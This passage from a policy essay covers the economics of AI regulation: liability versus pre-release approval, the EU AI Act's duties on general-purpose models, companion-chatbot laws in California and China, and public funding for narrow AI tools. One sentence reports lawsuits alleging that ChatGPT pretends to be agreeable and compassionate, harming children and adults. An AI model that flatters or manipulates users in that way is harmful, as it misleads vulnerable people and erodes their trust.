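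A 10% chance of losing $100 billion reduces the value of success by only $10 billion, so the company's value today would fall from $3 billion to $2.7 billion. The chance of that loss would have to be about 73% to bring today's value down to $0.8 billion.

Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay but can't collect the money. Venture firms have a further reason not to worry, because one bankruptcy doesn't affect their other investments. Early investors may also have sold their shares before the disaster. The sale protects them fully only if the buyers underestimated the danger, which they often do when enthusiasm is high.

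Under Aguirre's plan, executives and directors could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and bankruptcy would not protect them from prison. Victims could also seek compensation from other responsible companies that still have money. A government could go further and require developers to set money aside or buy insurance before they run a dangerous system, although insurers cap what they pay. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately not the right way to prevent large-scale harm, and wants regulators to take over that role.

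### Why rules before release may act sooner

A rule that cut the general company's chance of success from 3% to 0.8% would lower its value by the same amount as adding $73 billion to its costs. If investors want a 20% annual return, three more years of testing would also lower the value, from $3 billion to $1.7 billion, even if the company were certain to pass.

Investors would feel the effects of an approval requirement much earlier than those of a lawsuit. A company that can't release its product without approval has to explain at its next funding round how it will get it. The risk of being refused approval doesn't depend on an accident, and bankruptcy doesn't weaken it. Aguirre wants developers of systems with all three properties to get a safety plan approved before training, and then to show before release that the risk of major harm is within a set limit.

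Such rules can also stop good products. Cutting the chance of success from 3% to 0.8% means that almost three-quarters of the companies that would have succeeded fail. The public gains if regulators can pick out the dangerous products, but otherwise it loses systems that might have designed drugs or made programmers more productive, and nobody will know which systems those were.

### What the EU AI Act asks of general models

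The EU AI Act is the main law now in force whose duties depend on how general a model is. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models also have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

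The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, which is hard to measure. The Commission's guidelines therefore also consider how much computing went into training and whether the model produces language, images or video. A large model that only transcribes speech would not count. The heavier duties normally start at 100 times the guidelines' computing threshold, though the Commission can also apply them to models below that level. Computing is easy to measure but a poor substitute for generality. If Flapping Airplanes succeeds in training AI with much less computing, a very capable general model could fall below the threshold for the heavier duties.

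The fines are large but would barely affect the valuations of the biggest labs. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion, or 0.1% of its $1.75 trillion valuation. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market, which would cost Anthropic far more.

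Companies that follow the EU's code of practice for these models also take on internal duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that they must name who oversees, manages, monitors and independently checks serious risks, and give those people enough staff, money and computing power. This could help a safety team under pressure to hurry, because managers who took its resources away would be breaking a written commitment.

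Fixed costs like these favour large companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, but all the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. The heavier duties mostly avoid this problem because they apply to the largest models, which only well-funded labs can afford to train. Smaller companies that build products on someone else's model usually don't face these duties.

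The Act also places duties on developers of narrow tools. A program that only sorts job applications counts as high-risk because of what employers use it for. Its developer will have to manage risks, check its data and design it so that a person can oversee it. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the oversight duty, which comes closest to protecting approval steps.

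Some companies may move to avoid strict rules, but the AI Act applies to any model sold in the EU, wherever it was trained. A company could still keep its best model out of Europe. Europeans would then lose the model's benefits but remain exposed to some of its dangers, such as attacks over the internet. Labs can more easily escape rules about training, by training in another country. Aguirre therefore wants an international agreement on the most dangerous systems.

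### Rules on humanlike companions

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations, but not bots that only do customer service. Operators must make clear that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If they know a user is a child, they must suggest a break at least every three hours. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

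China's internet regulator published stricter draft rules in December 2025. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as children, and required a human operator to take over when a user talked about suicide. It barred companies from setting out to replace users' social contacts or make users dependent. It also required a safety assessment for services with a million registered users.

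Rules like these make humanlike design less valuable to investors. If reminders shortened the average session on a companion app by a tenth, the app's advertising revenue would fall by roughly a tenth. But California's reminder appears only after three hours of conversation, so it will affect few users.

American states are also using older laws. Boone reports that at least eight had sued OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults, with claims that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate. If the states win, companies will have to treat a warm personality as a legal risk as well as an attraction.

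Rules on humanlike design cost companies less to follow than rules on generality. A developer can remove a chatbot's apparent affection and still sell it to accountants, but a general model restricted to one task would lose most of its customers. Rules on humanlike design would mainly harm lonely people who benefit from a companion chatbot, and the evidence on how many do is mixed.

### Public money for narrow tools

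Governments can also make narrow tools more attractive to investors by buying them. A contract usually raises a company's valuation more than a grant of the same size. If investors value a company at 20 times its revenue and expect a $10 million yearly contract to continue, the contract adds $200 million to the valuation. A single $10 million grant adds about $10 million.

Closing the gap in the example with public money would still be difficult. Even if the government guaranteed the narrow company's success, the company would be worth $2 billion, less than the general company's $3 billion. If its chance of success stayed at 40%, success would have to be worth $7.5 billion instead of $2 billion to match the general company. A government could raise the value of success by promising in advance to buy large quantities of a tool that met its safety tests, much as donors promised $1.5 billion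 for pneumococcal vaccines in 2009, but few narrow tools would justify a promise large enough to close the gap.

The alternative is to pay for the work without involving investors. Bengio started LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors to develop his Scientist AI. A government could fund similar work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety.

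| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHS diagnostic fund, England (2023) | £21m | Tools that help to read scans |
| British safety guarantees programme (2024) | £59m | AI with provable limits |
| LawZero's first donations (2025) | About $30m | AI that explains and predicts without acting |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI companies (2025) | Up to $800m | Mainly AI agents for national security |
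| Ineffable's first round (2026) | $1.1bn | Superintelligence |
| Anthropic's sale of shares (2026) | $81bn | General models |

Ineffable raised about 37 times LawZero's starting funds in one round, and Anthropic raised 2,700 times those starting funds. LawZero can't match those companies' salaries or computing power. Someone could also turn a finished Scientist AI into an agent.

Governments don't consistently prefer narrow tools. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That maximum is more than six times LawZero's first budget. Another part of the same government can therefore outspend a ministry that wants safer AI.

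Public bodies can also build narrow tools themselves. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which its member countries fund, began running its own AI forecasting system in February 2025. It had decades of weather records to train on and national weather services ready to use the results, so it didn't need to convince investors that the market would be huge. Hospitals and tax offices also have good records and a clear job, though they would find it harder to hire engineers.

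A public fund for narrow tools would not have to match what investors spend on general AI, because many of these tools are much cheaper to build. The $1.1 billion that Ineffable raised would cover 11 funding rounds the size of Scaled Cognition's or, at $1.30 to the pound, about 40 funds the size of the NHS one, based on their original amounts.
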